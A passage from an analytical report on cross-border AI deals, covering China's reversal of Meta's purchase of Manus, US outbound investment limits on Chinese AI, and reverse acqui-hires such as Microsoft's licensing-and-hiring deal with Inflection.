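The commerce ministry had mentioned several other laws, and O'Melveny explains why they were less useful. Export controls and data rules can restrict what a company transfers abroad, but they do not let officials reverse a change of owner. A merger investigation would have taken longer, required evidence of harm to competition and ended in a published, reasoned decision. Security review allowed officials to undo the whole purchase without giving reasons.

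Lawyers have also tried to infer the security risk. Zhou thinks officials were worried about a transfer of controlled technology, the movement of data linked to China, an apparent attempt to avoid regulation and the loss of a leading AI company to an American rival. Zhong Lun emphasises the rivalry, arguing that Meta lacked an agent that could work across its social networks, and that China is strongest at applying AI while the United States leads in general-purpose models. The purchase would therefore have helped an American company where it was weak.

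Morgan Lewis adds that other founders could have copied each step if Manus had completed its sale undisturbed. Concern about that precedent may best explain such a drastic order against a company of about 100 people, since officials could accept recovering little from Manus itself if they deterred the next sale.

Officials could instead have cleared the deal with conditions, such as limits on data transfers, and companies can change their plans during a review. Chambers suspects that the two sides discussed such options and failed to agree, but neither has published an account of any talks.

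### How Meta gave the company back

China could not simply transfer the shares of a Singapore company that an American company owned. Morgan Lewis argues that enforcement in such cases depends on what the parties still have in China, such as the buyer's sales or suppliers, the founders' relatives, or the company's customers or staff. Two of Manus's founders were reportedly in China and had been advised not to leave, which gave officials considerable leverage.

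As first steps in the separation, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and blocked Manus staff from its internal systems by June, according to reports that 雷达财经 cites. It also told its own employees not to use Manus's tools for internal projects.

The founders and several earlier investors then bought the company back. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026), citing a person close to Manus, reported that the investors paid Meta $2 billion. The investors included Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia. Bloomberg reported in July that Tencent had taken over the stake Benchmark held before the sale to Meta and had become the largest outside shareholder.

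Meta therefore seems to have recovered roughly what it paid. Its main losses were the work it had put into combining the two businesses and any increase in Manus's value.

Manus announced on 11 August that it would soon be independent again. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) warned that the company would delete data that certain users had generated since Meta bought it. Those users could download a backup and restore their data after two days without access. Manus said it had to delete the data to comply with rules in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name.

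The deletion removed records from Manus's systems and let the independent company start again with the same data, but it did not erase what Meta's engineers had learned from those records or from working with Manus's staff. Chambers doubts that anyone can fully restore an AI company to its earlier state once its team and systems have merged with the buyer's.

Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September under its founding team of Xiao, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao. On 8 October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline amount is in Singapore dollars). Bloomberg had reported in September that Manus was seeking a valuation of about $4 billion, twice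 the price of the buyback.

Manus had grown quickly under Meta. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions at their current level, passed $100 million in December 2025 and reached $400 million to $500 million by the end of June 2026, according to press reports that 雷达财经 cites. Much of the financial benefit of that growth went to the investors who bought back the company in July.

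### Who owns Manus now and where its staff work

| | Before the sale, December 2025 | Under Meta, early 2026 | After the October 2026 funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owners | Founders, Benchmark, Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund | Meta | Founders, Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund, Boyu, IDG |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore, with no known plan to move |
| Staff | 105 in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco | About 100 due to join Meta's AI organisation | Recruiting in China and abroad |
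| Service in China | None | None | In preparation |

Exact shareholdings are not public. If the $4 billion valuation is right and includes the new money, investors in the October round bought about an eighth of the company. The founders and the investors who took part in the buyback would then hold most of the rest. The known outside investors are all Chinese firms, though investment funds can raise money from several countries.

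Manus's ownership is now more Chinese than it was before Meta bought the company, because Benchmark, an American firm, has sold its stake. If the reported valuations are right, Benchmark invested when Manus was worth about $500 million and sold when it was worth about $2 billion.

As far as anyone outside the company can tell, Manus's staff have not moved back to China, though its shares have. The two co-founders who reportedly received travel advice may be exceptions, since it is not publicly known whether they can now travel freely. Manus still stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

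That could change as Manus returns to the Chinese market. In September Xiao said the company was preparing a version for China, and in October it advertised more than ten kinds of jobs in China and abroad, including product designer and business analyst. Manus also announced a partnership in October with OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, to put its agent on smartphones. These plans could create jobs in China without bringing back any of the engineers who left in 2025.

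Some of the know-how may have stayed in China, because employees who lost their jobs when Manus moved to Singapore could have joined other Chinese companies, several of which were building their own agents.

### What Meta kept

Meta had access to Manus's staff and systems for about five months before the data cut-off in June. According to O'Melveny, Manus's operations were already integrated with Meta's when China issued the order. Meta's engineers could have learned how Manus divides a long task into steps, recovers from mistakes and keeps costs down. A court or regulator would find it very hard to stop them from using that knowledge.

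On 8 September, a week after Manus became independent, Meta released a personal agent, Muse. It had more than 2.5 million downloads within 13 days and topped the American charts for free apps. Deutscher reports that Meta had stepped up its own work on agents after the Manus deal failed.

The timing suggests that Meta was developing Muse while it still owned Manus, but this is not evidence that Meta used Manus's code or methods. Meta has a large AI research organisation, and many companies were building agents by then. Muse shows that the order failed to keep Meta out of the agent market. At most, China delayed Meta's entry by some months and made it rely more on its own staff.

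### Agents that run on other companies' models

Manus is not a frontier developer, and another company can supply the language model its product runs on. Deutscher describes the main improvement in Manus 2.0, released in September 2026, as a new "harness", the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. In one test configuration, the new harness used 23.2 per cent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

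When Manus launched in 2025, Ji said that it used Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Manus's product announcements show that it has also used image models from OpenAI and Google, including an OpenAI model added in April 2026, when Meta still owned Manus. Since September, users have been able to connect Manus to their own accounts with model suppliers.

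This dependence was controversial from the start. According to Geopolitechs, critics asked whether Manus had made a real technical advance or had cleverly combined existing models and tools, and the company never disclosed enough to settle the question. Manus reported the best result at the time on GAIA, a test of how well AI assistants complete practical tasks. A good harness can produce better results from the same model, so Manus's engineers had valuable skills even if they did not train the model.

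Returning Manus to Chinese owners could not give Beijing control of a frontier model, because Manus did not have one. It may even have made Manus's access to American models less secure. The American export directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly such access can end, and a company with Chinese owners is a more likely target for the next restriction than a subsidiary of Meta.

The rest of China's AI industry also did not depend on Manus, and would have had capable agents whether or not Meta kept it. In July 2026 Tencent's WorkBuddy agent had 6.6 million monthly users and a rival from ByteDance had 1.9 million, according to figures that 雷达财经 cites. Manus had no service in China.

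### What would have happened without the order

Without the order, Meta would probably have kept Manus in Singapore for at least a few years, because the staff were already there and both companies had said that operations would continue. Some engineers might have moved to Meta's offices in California. Manus would also have had little reason to prepare a Chinese service, since Meta had promised to end Manus's business in China.

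The order therefore most clearly affected who owns Manus and which market it will serve. It also ended Meta's authority to assign Manus's engineers to Meta projects, which may matter more than where the engineers are located. An engineer who stays in Singapore but goes from working for Meta to working for an independent Manus stops adding to Meta's capability and helps a competitor with Chinese shareholders instead.

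The order could not bind individual engineers. Meta can still offer jobs to Manus staff in Singapore, Tokyo or San Francisco, and those outside China can accept without Chinese government approval. Manus's new funding and higher valuation make such moves less likely, because employees who hold shares have more reason to stay. No large departure to Meta is publicly known.

### Whether founders will stay or leave sooner

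Supporters of the order expect it to keep talent and technology in China. Chambers describes a pattern in which founders use China's engineers, data, infrastructure and cheap electricity to build a product, then move abroad and sell to an American company. The order makes that sale much riskier because the buyer might have to give the company back months later. American buyers may therefore offer less or stay away, and founders who can't count on a sale have less reason to move abroad.

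Manus's later success supports this argument. Its October funding round was the largest that any Chinese developer of AI applications had disclosed, according to 雷达财经, and its reported valuation was higher than the price Meta had paid. Founders can now see that staying under Chinese ownership may be profitable. But Manus was unusually famous and had already built a large overseas business, partly under Meta. A less successful start-up might find no Chinese investor willing to replace an American buyer.

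The opposing view is that the order gives founders a reason to leave China earlier. Chambers attributes China's claim over Manus to work done in China, and explicitly not to the founders' ancestry. Morgan Lewis likewise expects weaker enforcement when founders and buyers have few remaining ties to the country. Suppose one founder hires ten engineers in Beijing and moves them to Singapore two years later, while another finishes a doctorate abroad and hires the first engineer in Singapore. By this reasoning, the first company remains exposed to Chinese review, while the second may never be. A founder who hopes to sell to an American company would therefore do better to build the company outside China from the start.

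Leaving China early also has drawbacks. A new company would lose easy access to Chinese engineers and investors before it had a product to show anyone else, and many founders have families they do not want to leave. People who already study or work abroad are best placed to do it. China could therefore keep more of its established start-ups and still lose some future ones, and those losses would be hard to notice.

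Both effects are plausible, but seven months after the order it is too early to measure them. A useful test would compare where Chinese founders of new AI companies hire their first engineers with where similar founders hired theirs before April 2026. Counting registered headquarters would be less useful, since Manus had already shown how easily a company can change where it is registered.

Chinese officials have tried to limit the alarm. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* that an NDRC spokesman denied that the government had ever told technology companies to refuse foreign investment. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. Zhong Lun says that Chinese companies may take foreign money, sell overseas and license their technology as long as they keep control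 of the company and its key technologies.

Founders have reason to doubt that the line will stay there. According to Geopolitechs, Bloomberg reported three days before the order that China was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American investment. Such a rule would cover minority stakes that leave founders in control, and might push some founders abroad before they raise any money.

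The order may also change how American officials treat companies that have left China. Before April 2026, a relocated start-up could argue that it was no longer Chinese and that American limits on investment in China did not apply to it. Morgan Lewis warns that China has undermined this argument by showing that it can still force such a company to undo a sale. American officials could now treat the company as subject to Chinese authority, even if its headquarters and staff are in Singapore, and therefore restrict American investment in it.

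## American limits on investing in Chinese AI

In spring 2025, well before Meta bought Manus, the US Treasury asked Benchmark, the venture capital firm that had led Manus's $75 million funding round, whether its investment fell under the new Outbound Investment Security Program. The program limits what Americans may invest in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing.

President Biden ordered the outbound investment programme in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. It is meant to stop American money and expertise from helping Chinese companies develop technology for China's armed forces and intelligence services, whereas CFIUS protects American companies from risky foreign owners.

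### What the programme bans and what investors must report

The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under American law, and to anyone in the United States. An American company must also report certain deals by foreign businesses it controls, and take all reasonable steps to stop those businesses from making banned deals. An American who works for a foreign fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor.

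For AI, the rules depend on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computation was used to train it. National Law Review gives the computing thresholds, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the separate tests based on use.

| AI system that the Chinese company develops | Treatment since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Banned |
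| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
| Trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, but under the limits above | Must report |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Must report |
| None of these | Outside the programme |

Suppose an American fund wants to invest $20 million in a Shanghai start-up that has trained a language model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The fund may invest but must report the deal. If the start-up had used 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and the investment would be illegal. It would also be illegal with 10 trillion tokens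 if most of the training data were DNA sequences.

The fund would have to do this calculation itself. Nixon Peabody (2024), a law firm, points out that the Treasury neither clears deals under these rules nor gives advisory opinions. Investors file their reports after a deal closes and get no equivalent of the CFIUS safe harbour.

The main exception covers publicly traded shares, whether on American or foreign exchanges. An American fund can buy shares in a listed Chinese AI developer that it could not have backed as a start-up, provided it gets no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. The programme also exempts index funds, some small stakes in investment funds, and deals completed before it began.

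The Treasury received about 100 reports in the first 21 months, covering both chips and AI. It issued its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it in October. Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, paid $200,000 for failing to report that a Chinese fund it controlled had put $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics and AI company (Newsroom America, *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). The case shows that the Treasury will pursue small deals, but it is little evidence of how many larger ones go unreported.

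### The 2025 law and the proposed ban on all AI

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence budget. A later president could have withdrawn Biden's order without Congress, but ending the programme now would take an act of Congress. The COINS Act extends the limits to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the list of technologies.

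Investors will be able to ask the Treasury for confidential, non-binding feedback on a planned deal. The law also authorises $150 million a year for two years, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). By comparison, CFIUS had about $45 million in fiscal 2025.

Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains that the law will take effect only when the Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by 13 March 2027. The Treasury published a draft on 22 October 2026 and is accepting comments until 7 December. The 2025 rules remain in force in the meantime, and the new ones would not apply to past deals.

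The draft would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, which it calls a "super intelligence system" after the administration's new name for AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes the change to the technology moving too fast for any single benchmark to separate advanced models from ordinary ones for long. The new definition would cover almost any product that runs on a model, including agents, drones and industrial robots. The hypothetical Shanghai investment would become illegal, as would an investment in a much smaller company that writes software for warehouse robots.

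Accounts differ on how the draft treats very small deals. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that it would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says that this floor only exempts smaller deals from reporting and does not permit banned ones. If so, the floor would not help AI investors, because the draft bans AI deals outright. The exception for listed shares would remain.

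### Benchmark and Manus

Manus still had its headquarters in Beijing when Benchmark invested in April 2025. Tencent and HSG were already shareholders, according to Foreign Investment Watch, a trade publication. Semafor revealed the Treasury's inquiry in May, citing two people familiar with it.

The case for the investment was that Manus did not train its own large models but ran its agent on other companies' models, so no Manus system had used enough computation to meet the thresholds. This argument is reasonable if the thresholds count only the computation a company uses itself. It is weaker if they count all the computation behind the finished product, because the underlying models had probably used far more than 10²³ operations. Manus also adapted some of Alibaba's Qwen models, which looks more like development than renting access.

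Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved to Singapore. The move came after the investment, so it should not have changed Benchmark's legal position, but it made Manus harder to present as a Chinese threat. The Treasury has not announced a penalty against Benchmark or an order to sell its stake, and Benchmark no longer owns one.

The draft rules would weaken both defences. Agent software would count as an AI system no matter who trained the model, and officials could consider where a company does most of its business as well as where it has its headquarters. The rules could also cover a company abroad if a Chinese citizen can direct its management, which could include many start-ups that Chinese founders run from Singapore.

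### China's limits on American money

China has also made American funding harder to accept. In April 2026, officials were reportedly considering whether to require approval for such investment, though the government has not published a general ban. A start-up may still hesitate after the Manus order, since officials could object to an American investor years after the money arrives.

Other new rules limit what a Chinese company can offer such an investor. Since June 2026, Chinese authorities have had wider powers to review transfers of capital, technology and staff out of the country, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). These powers cover sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes there. American funds have often required Chinese founders to move key staff overseas, so a company may now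 need Chinese approval to meet an American investor's terms.

In October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of export bans and restrictions. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both larger than that. The draft also lists AI agents, which the old list did not clearly cover.

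These export rules do not forbid a Chinese developer from selling shares to an American, but they could stop it from giving the buyer detailed technical information, which investors often want before committing large sums.

### American investment fell before the rules began

American investors once played a large part in Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American investors took part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, about 17 per cent of all investments in Chinese AI companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the total. That sum includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same rounds, so the Americans themselves contributed less.

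The decline began well before 2025, and before Biden signed the order. American venture investment in China, across all sectors, fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters published in August 2023. China's crackdown on its own technology companies had made investors nervous, and it had become harder for Chinese start-ups to list in New York. Some funds may also have held back because they expected American restrictions. In 2023 Sequoia, one of the most active American firms in China, announced that its Chinese arm would become a separate firm, HSG.

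Many American investors had already left the market by the time the outbound programme took effect. The programme may have kept them from returning when interest in Chinese AI revived in 2025, but we can't tell from the 100 or so reports to the Treasury. The reports don't include banned deals that investors dropped, and the published total doesn't separate AI from chips.

### Where Chinese developers get their money

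Leading Chinese developers have got most of their money from mainland China or Hong Kong. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the best-known model start-ups, each raised more than $500 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba and Tencent have backed Moonshot, and Alibaba also pays for its own Qwen models. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research.

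Chinese AI companies can also raise money from Gulf investors. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Prosperity7, the Saudi fund that CFIUS had forced to sell its stake in Rain AI, was joining a $400 million funding round for Zhipu. American outbound investment rules do not apply to a Saudi fund unless Americans control it or direct its investments.

The Hong Kong listings also reopened a route for American money. An American fund that could not have bought new shares in Zhipu before its listing can now buy the company's shares on the exchange, under the exception for public securities. Most of these purchases put no new money into the company, because the seller is another investor. But they support the share price, which helps the company raise more later.

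### Capital or chips

Chinese models have remained close to American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If a shortage of American capital had held them back, the gap would probably have widened as that capital left, but there is no clear sign that it did.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an unusually rich backer, so his experience may not be typical. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres may delay new models from Zhipu and Moonshot, according to *The U.S. Tightens Restrictions on Computing Power* (2026), an article on Easy Mandarin News, a language-learning site that summarises news reports. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies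 must get an American licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and neither developer can solve that problem just by selling more shares.

Money still matters, because a developer with more of it can outbid others for scarce chips. Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 raised $65 billion, about 50 times what Zhipu and MiniMax together raised in their January listings. American venture capital probably would not have closed so large a gap between Chinese start-ups and their American rivals. Benchmark's whole round for Manus was $75 million, and the American investors who could invest far more already had the option of backing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

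On this evidence, chip controls have probably slowed Chinese frontier developers more than investment limits have. The effect on younger companies is harder to judge, because start-ups that never found a first investor barely appear in the data.

### Contacts and skills

Supporters of the programme argue that the main concern was always the help that comes with American money, rather than the amount. The order that created the programme refers to the "intangible benefits" of American investment, such as help with management, introductions to customers and skilled recruits, and a reputation that attracts other investors. A well-connected investor can help a young company more than one who offers more money but knows nobody in the industry. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology just as technology transfer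 can.

The rules exempt listed shares for the same reason. A venture investor with a board seat often recruits engineers for the company and advises its founders, but a fund that buys a few thousand shares in Hong Kong does neither.

The counterargument is that Chinese investors can now provide most of these benefits themselves. HSG kept its partners and contacts when it separated from Sequoia, so experience gained under an American firm stayed in Chinese venture capital. Tencent can offer a start-up computing power and access to a huge number of users. Manus found Chinese investors to replace Benchmark.

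Chinese backers are a less obvious substitute for American ones when a company wants American customers or an eventual sale to an American buyer. Both were valuable to Manus, which earned its revenue outside China, but they matter much less to a developer such as Zhipu, which has a large home market and a listing in Hong Kong.

Ties to American investors can also draw a company out of China. Manus left for Singapore within months of Benchmark's investment, though probably not only because of it, since Manus also wanted foreign customers and access to American models. The Treasury was investigating whether American money was strengthening a Chinese AI company as the company was leaving China. A flat ban would reduce the help that American investors give to developers who stay, but it would also remove one incentive for others to leave.

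## Microsoft and Inflection: licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In March 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million to Inflection, a Silicon Valley start-up that trained its own AI models, and hired almost all of its staff, including the team that had built its chatbot. Microsoft also got the right to use Inflection's technology, but it did not buy the company, which kept its owners, name and chatbot.

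Lawyers call this a reverse acqui-hire. In an ordinary acqui-hire, a buyer purchases a company mainly to obtain its staff. In a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer licenses the technology and hires the key staff, and the company continues to exist. American technology companies have since used versions of this structure in at least seven more deals, for more than $40 billion in total. CFIUS had no role in any of them, because every buyer was American.

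### What Microsoft paid for

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. They designed its chatbot, Pi, as a supportive companion that could hold a conversation and give advice. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, Fridman's 2026 article in the University of Chicago Law Review, reports that Inflection raised more than $1.5 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and that they valued it at over $4 billion.

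Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated the deal. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), lists five parts:

- job offers to Inflection's staff, including Suleyman, who became head of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Simonyan, who became its chief scientist;
- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property;
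- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claim over the hiring;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection, with fewer restrictions on how it could spend the money;
- a transition agreement, under which Microsoft lent some of the former staff back to Inflection for technical support.

The CMA removed the sums and headcounts from the published decision. Fridman, drawing on press reports, puts the licence fee at $620 million, the payment for the waiver at $30 million and Inflection's staff at about 70, nearly all of whom moved to Microsoft.

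The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could go on using and selling the same models, but Microsoft now employed the people who knew how to improve them. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, which the CMA treated as part of the deal's overall effect.

### What remained of Inflection

Inflection appointed Sean White as chief executive on the day the companies announced the deal. He had to rebuild the company with new staff, who at first relied on help from those who had just left. Inflection turned from consumers to business customers and offered its models through Microsoft's cloud service, among other channels. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power, and let them export their conversations.

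Inflection used Microsoft's $650 million to pay its investors. This was less than half of what the company had raised, so it could have repaid them all in full only by adding unspent funds.

### Why the two sides avoided a sale

Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of Inflection. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. It said it wanted the licence so that the former Inflection staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

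Inflection also had reasons to make the deal. The CMA heard that the company was struggling to keep Pi good enough to compete with the leading models. At Microsoft, the team could keep working on consumer AI with far more money. Inflection's investors got cash, and the remaining company tried a different business.

The structure also let Microsoft and Inflection avoid an American merger filing. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act), companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large purchases of shares or assets, then wait up to 30 days, or longer if officials investigate. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that a buyer can put a hired team to work within weeks, while a merger can take months or years.

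Fridman suspects that avoiding review was the main motive, since the start-ups in these deals were successful enough to be worth buying outright. The CMA's evidence on Inflection does not fit that description well. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of British chatbot use and, unlike many rivals, had failed to sustain any growth in users. Even if Inflection looked promising to investors, it may have had good reason to accept the first serious offer.

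Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair under President Trump, blames the license-and-hire structure on the previous administration, which he says was trying to block every deal. Research cited by American Action Forum found that start-up purchases made up 2 per cent of the deals that American competition authorities challenged from 2011 to 2019, and 15.2 per cent from 2020 to 2023. Fear of a challenge probably influenced Microsoft in 2024. But companies kept using the structure after Biden left office, for much larger sums, so speed must matter to them too.

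### How the CMA came to treat a team as a business

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities and need not be a legal entity. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the Supreme Court distinguished taking over a working business from acquiring only "bare assets", which the buyer could have got by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market.

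Microsoft argued that it had done only the second. The Inflection employees who joined it had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Others had stayed at Inflection or gone to other employers. Inflection still owned its products and decided what to do with them.

The CMA concluded that hiring Inflection's core team would have counted as acquiring an enterprise even without the licence. AI models become obsolete quickly unless developers keep working on them, so the CMA considered the development team to be the core of any business that makes them. Inflection's team brought shared projects, know-how and ways of working to Microsoft, and continued its plans for consumer products there. The two companies had also arranged the move together, since Microsoft made its offers only after Inflection had agreed to the waiver.

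That alone did not give the CMA jurisdiction. Inflection's British turnover was too low, so the CMA relied on the alternative test, which requires the companies together to account for at least a quarter of the British supply of some product or service. It measured their share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60 to 70 per cent, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. The CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, on the ground that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in it in 2019. A buyer without a large chatbot could have hired the same team without British review.

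The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, less than two months after opening its formal investigation. It asked whether customers would lose a strong competitor. Rivals did not see Pi as a serious threat and could have copied its more emotional style if customers had wanted it. Potential business customers did not find Inflection's models more attractive than those of established competitors. Under this test, a company can absorb an entire team of model developers if the team's product was selling badly.

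### Germany, the European Union and the United States

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar view of the law almost three months later. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it described the hiring, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, as a de facto takeover. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, the authority had not previously thought it could deal with direct hiring through merger control. The price exceeded the €400 million threshold above which German law can cover a company with little revenue, but that rule also requires substantial operations in Germany. Pi had too few German users, so the authority closed the case.

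Seven EU countries had asked the European Commission to review the deal. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that a country cannot refer a deal to the Commission if it has no power to review the deal itself. All seven then withdrew their requests, according to the European Commission (2024). The Commission took no decision, but Foo reported for Reuters that it still regarded the agreements as a merger under EU law, partly because Inflection had switched to a different business.

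The FTC opened an investigation in 2024 and had published no findings by May 2026, more than two years after the deal. It had a stronger interest in the case than the other authorities because both companies were American.

### The deals that followed

Later buyers varied the formula. The table lists the best-known deals, with figures from Fridman up to July 2025.

| Start-up and buyer | Date | Payment | Staff who moved | Crossed a border? |
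|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 | No |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Founders and almost two-thirds of staff | No |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 employees | No |
| Covariant, Amazon | August 2024 | $380 million | Founders and about a quarter of staff | No |
| Scale AI, Meta | June 2025 | $14 billion, for a 49 per cent stake | Chief executive and some senior engineers | No |
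| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Several key staff | No |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | Founder and several other executives, possibly most of the staff | No |
| Poolside, Nvidia | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | 109 | Possibly |

Groq designs chips that run trained AI models. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the lower price and mentions only executives among those who left. Groq was last valued at $7 billion before the deal, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia therefore paid well over twice that valuation for a licence that other companies can also buy. Groq still runs its own cloud computing service.

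Poolside makes models that write software, especially for government and defence customers. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia is licensing its model-building software, and that the company insists in a letter that the deal is not an acquisition. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *輝達付60億美元取得Poolside AI模型授權 吸納對方員工* (2026) that Poolside's three founders are staying and that the company plans to pay the $6 billion to existing investors by the end of 2027. Those investors also keep their shares in Poolside, which Nvidia valued at $12 billion.

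Wallstreetcn's 杨 reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* that Poolside has offices in the United States and Paris. If some of the 109 employees work in Paris, Nvidia hired part of a French team without buying a French company.

Outcomes for everyone else have varied widely. Fridman reports that Adept's investors only got their money back, while Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion. Employees without an offer from the buyer often see their shares lose most of their value. Siegel Singh (2026) argues in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit* that engineers who fear being left behind will choose a large company from the start. That would concentrate talent further, though she offers no data showing that this is happening yet.

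The start-up can also lose its customers. Scale AI prepared training data for several competing AI developers, and Google was its largest client. Google and OpenAI ended their contracts after Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, because they did not want Meta to learn about their work.

### Concentration that CFIUS cannot review

By the simplest count, the Inflection deal removed one independent developer of large models. The team moved from one American employer to another, so the number of countries with such developers stayed the same. Because both companies are American, CFIUS would have had no role even if Microsoft had bought every share, so the licensing structure avoids only a merger filing.

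Security officials might not object to any of this, since an American team with more money and computing power could help keep the United States ahead of China. But they would probably worry if a foreign company hired 109 people from a supplier of defence software, and the choice between a takeover and a licence matters a great deal for such a buyer.

It is hard to say how much the structure itself increased concentration. If Microsoft had been required to file, it might have bought Inflection openly, and the CMA's findings suggest it would have had a good chance of approval. Or it might have hired Suleyman and his closest colleagues without paying Inflection anything. Inflection could have stayed independent for a while, but only by continuing to raise large sums for a chatbot that was not gaining users. The team would probably have ended up at a larger company anyway. Groq and Poolside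 were in stronger positions, so the structure may have made more difference in their cases.

### One foreign deal under three laws

Suppose a foreign company with no government shareholders offers $1 billion to a developer that trains large language models and has 80 employees. In the first version, the company buys all the developer's shares. In the second, it pays $900 million for a non-exclusive licence to the model weights and training code and $100 million for a promise not to sue, and it hires 70 of the employees. The original shareholders then still own the developer, which has ten employees left.

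If the developer is American, CFIUS can review the takeover, although the parties would probably have no duty to file, because model weights are not currently a critical technology. It is uncertain whether CFIUS could review the second version, in which the buyer licenses the technology and hires the staff, and no public case has settled the question. The buyer would argue that it controls nothing, since the developer still has its owners, its brand and its models. It could add that a foreign company may open an American subsidiary, recruit staff and buy technology without any review. CFIUS could answer that a team, its know-how and its code together make up a business, even if the developer keeps its name. The law behind CFIUS also covers arrangements designed to evade it, but officials would have to show that this was the purpose.

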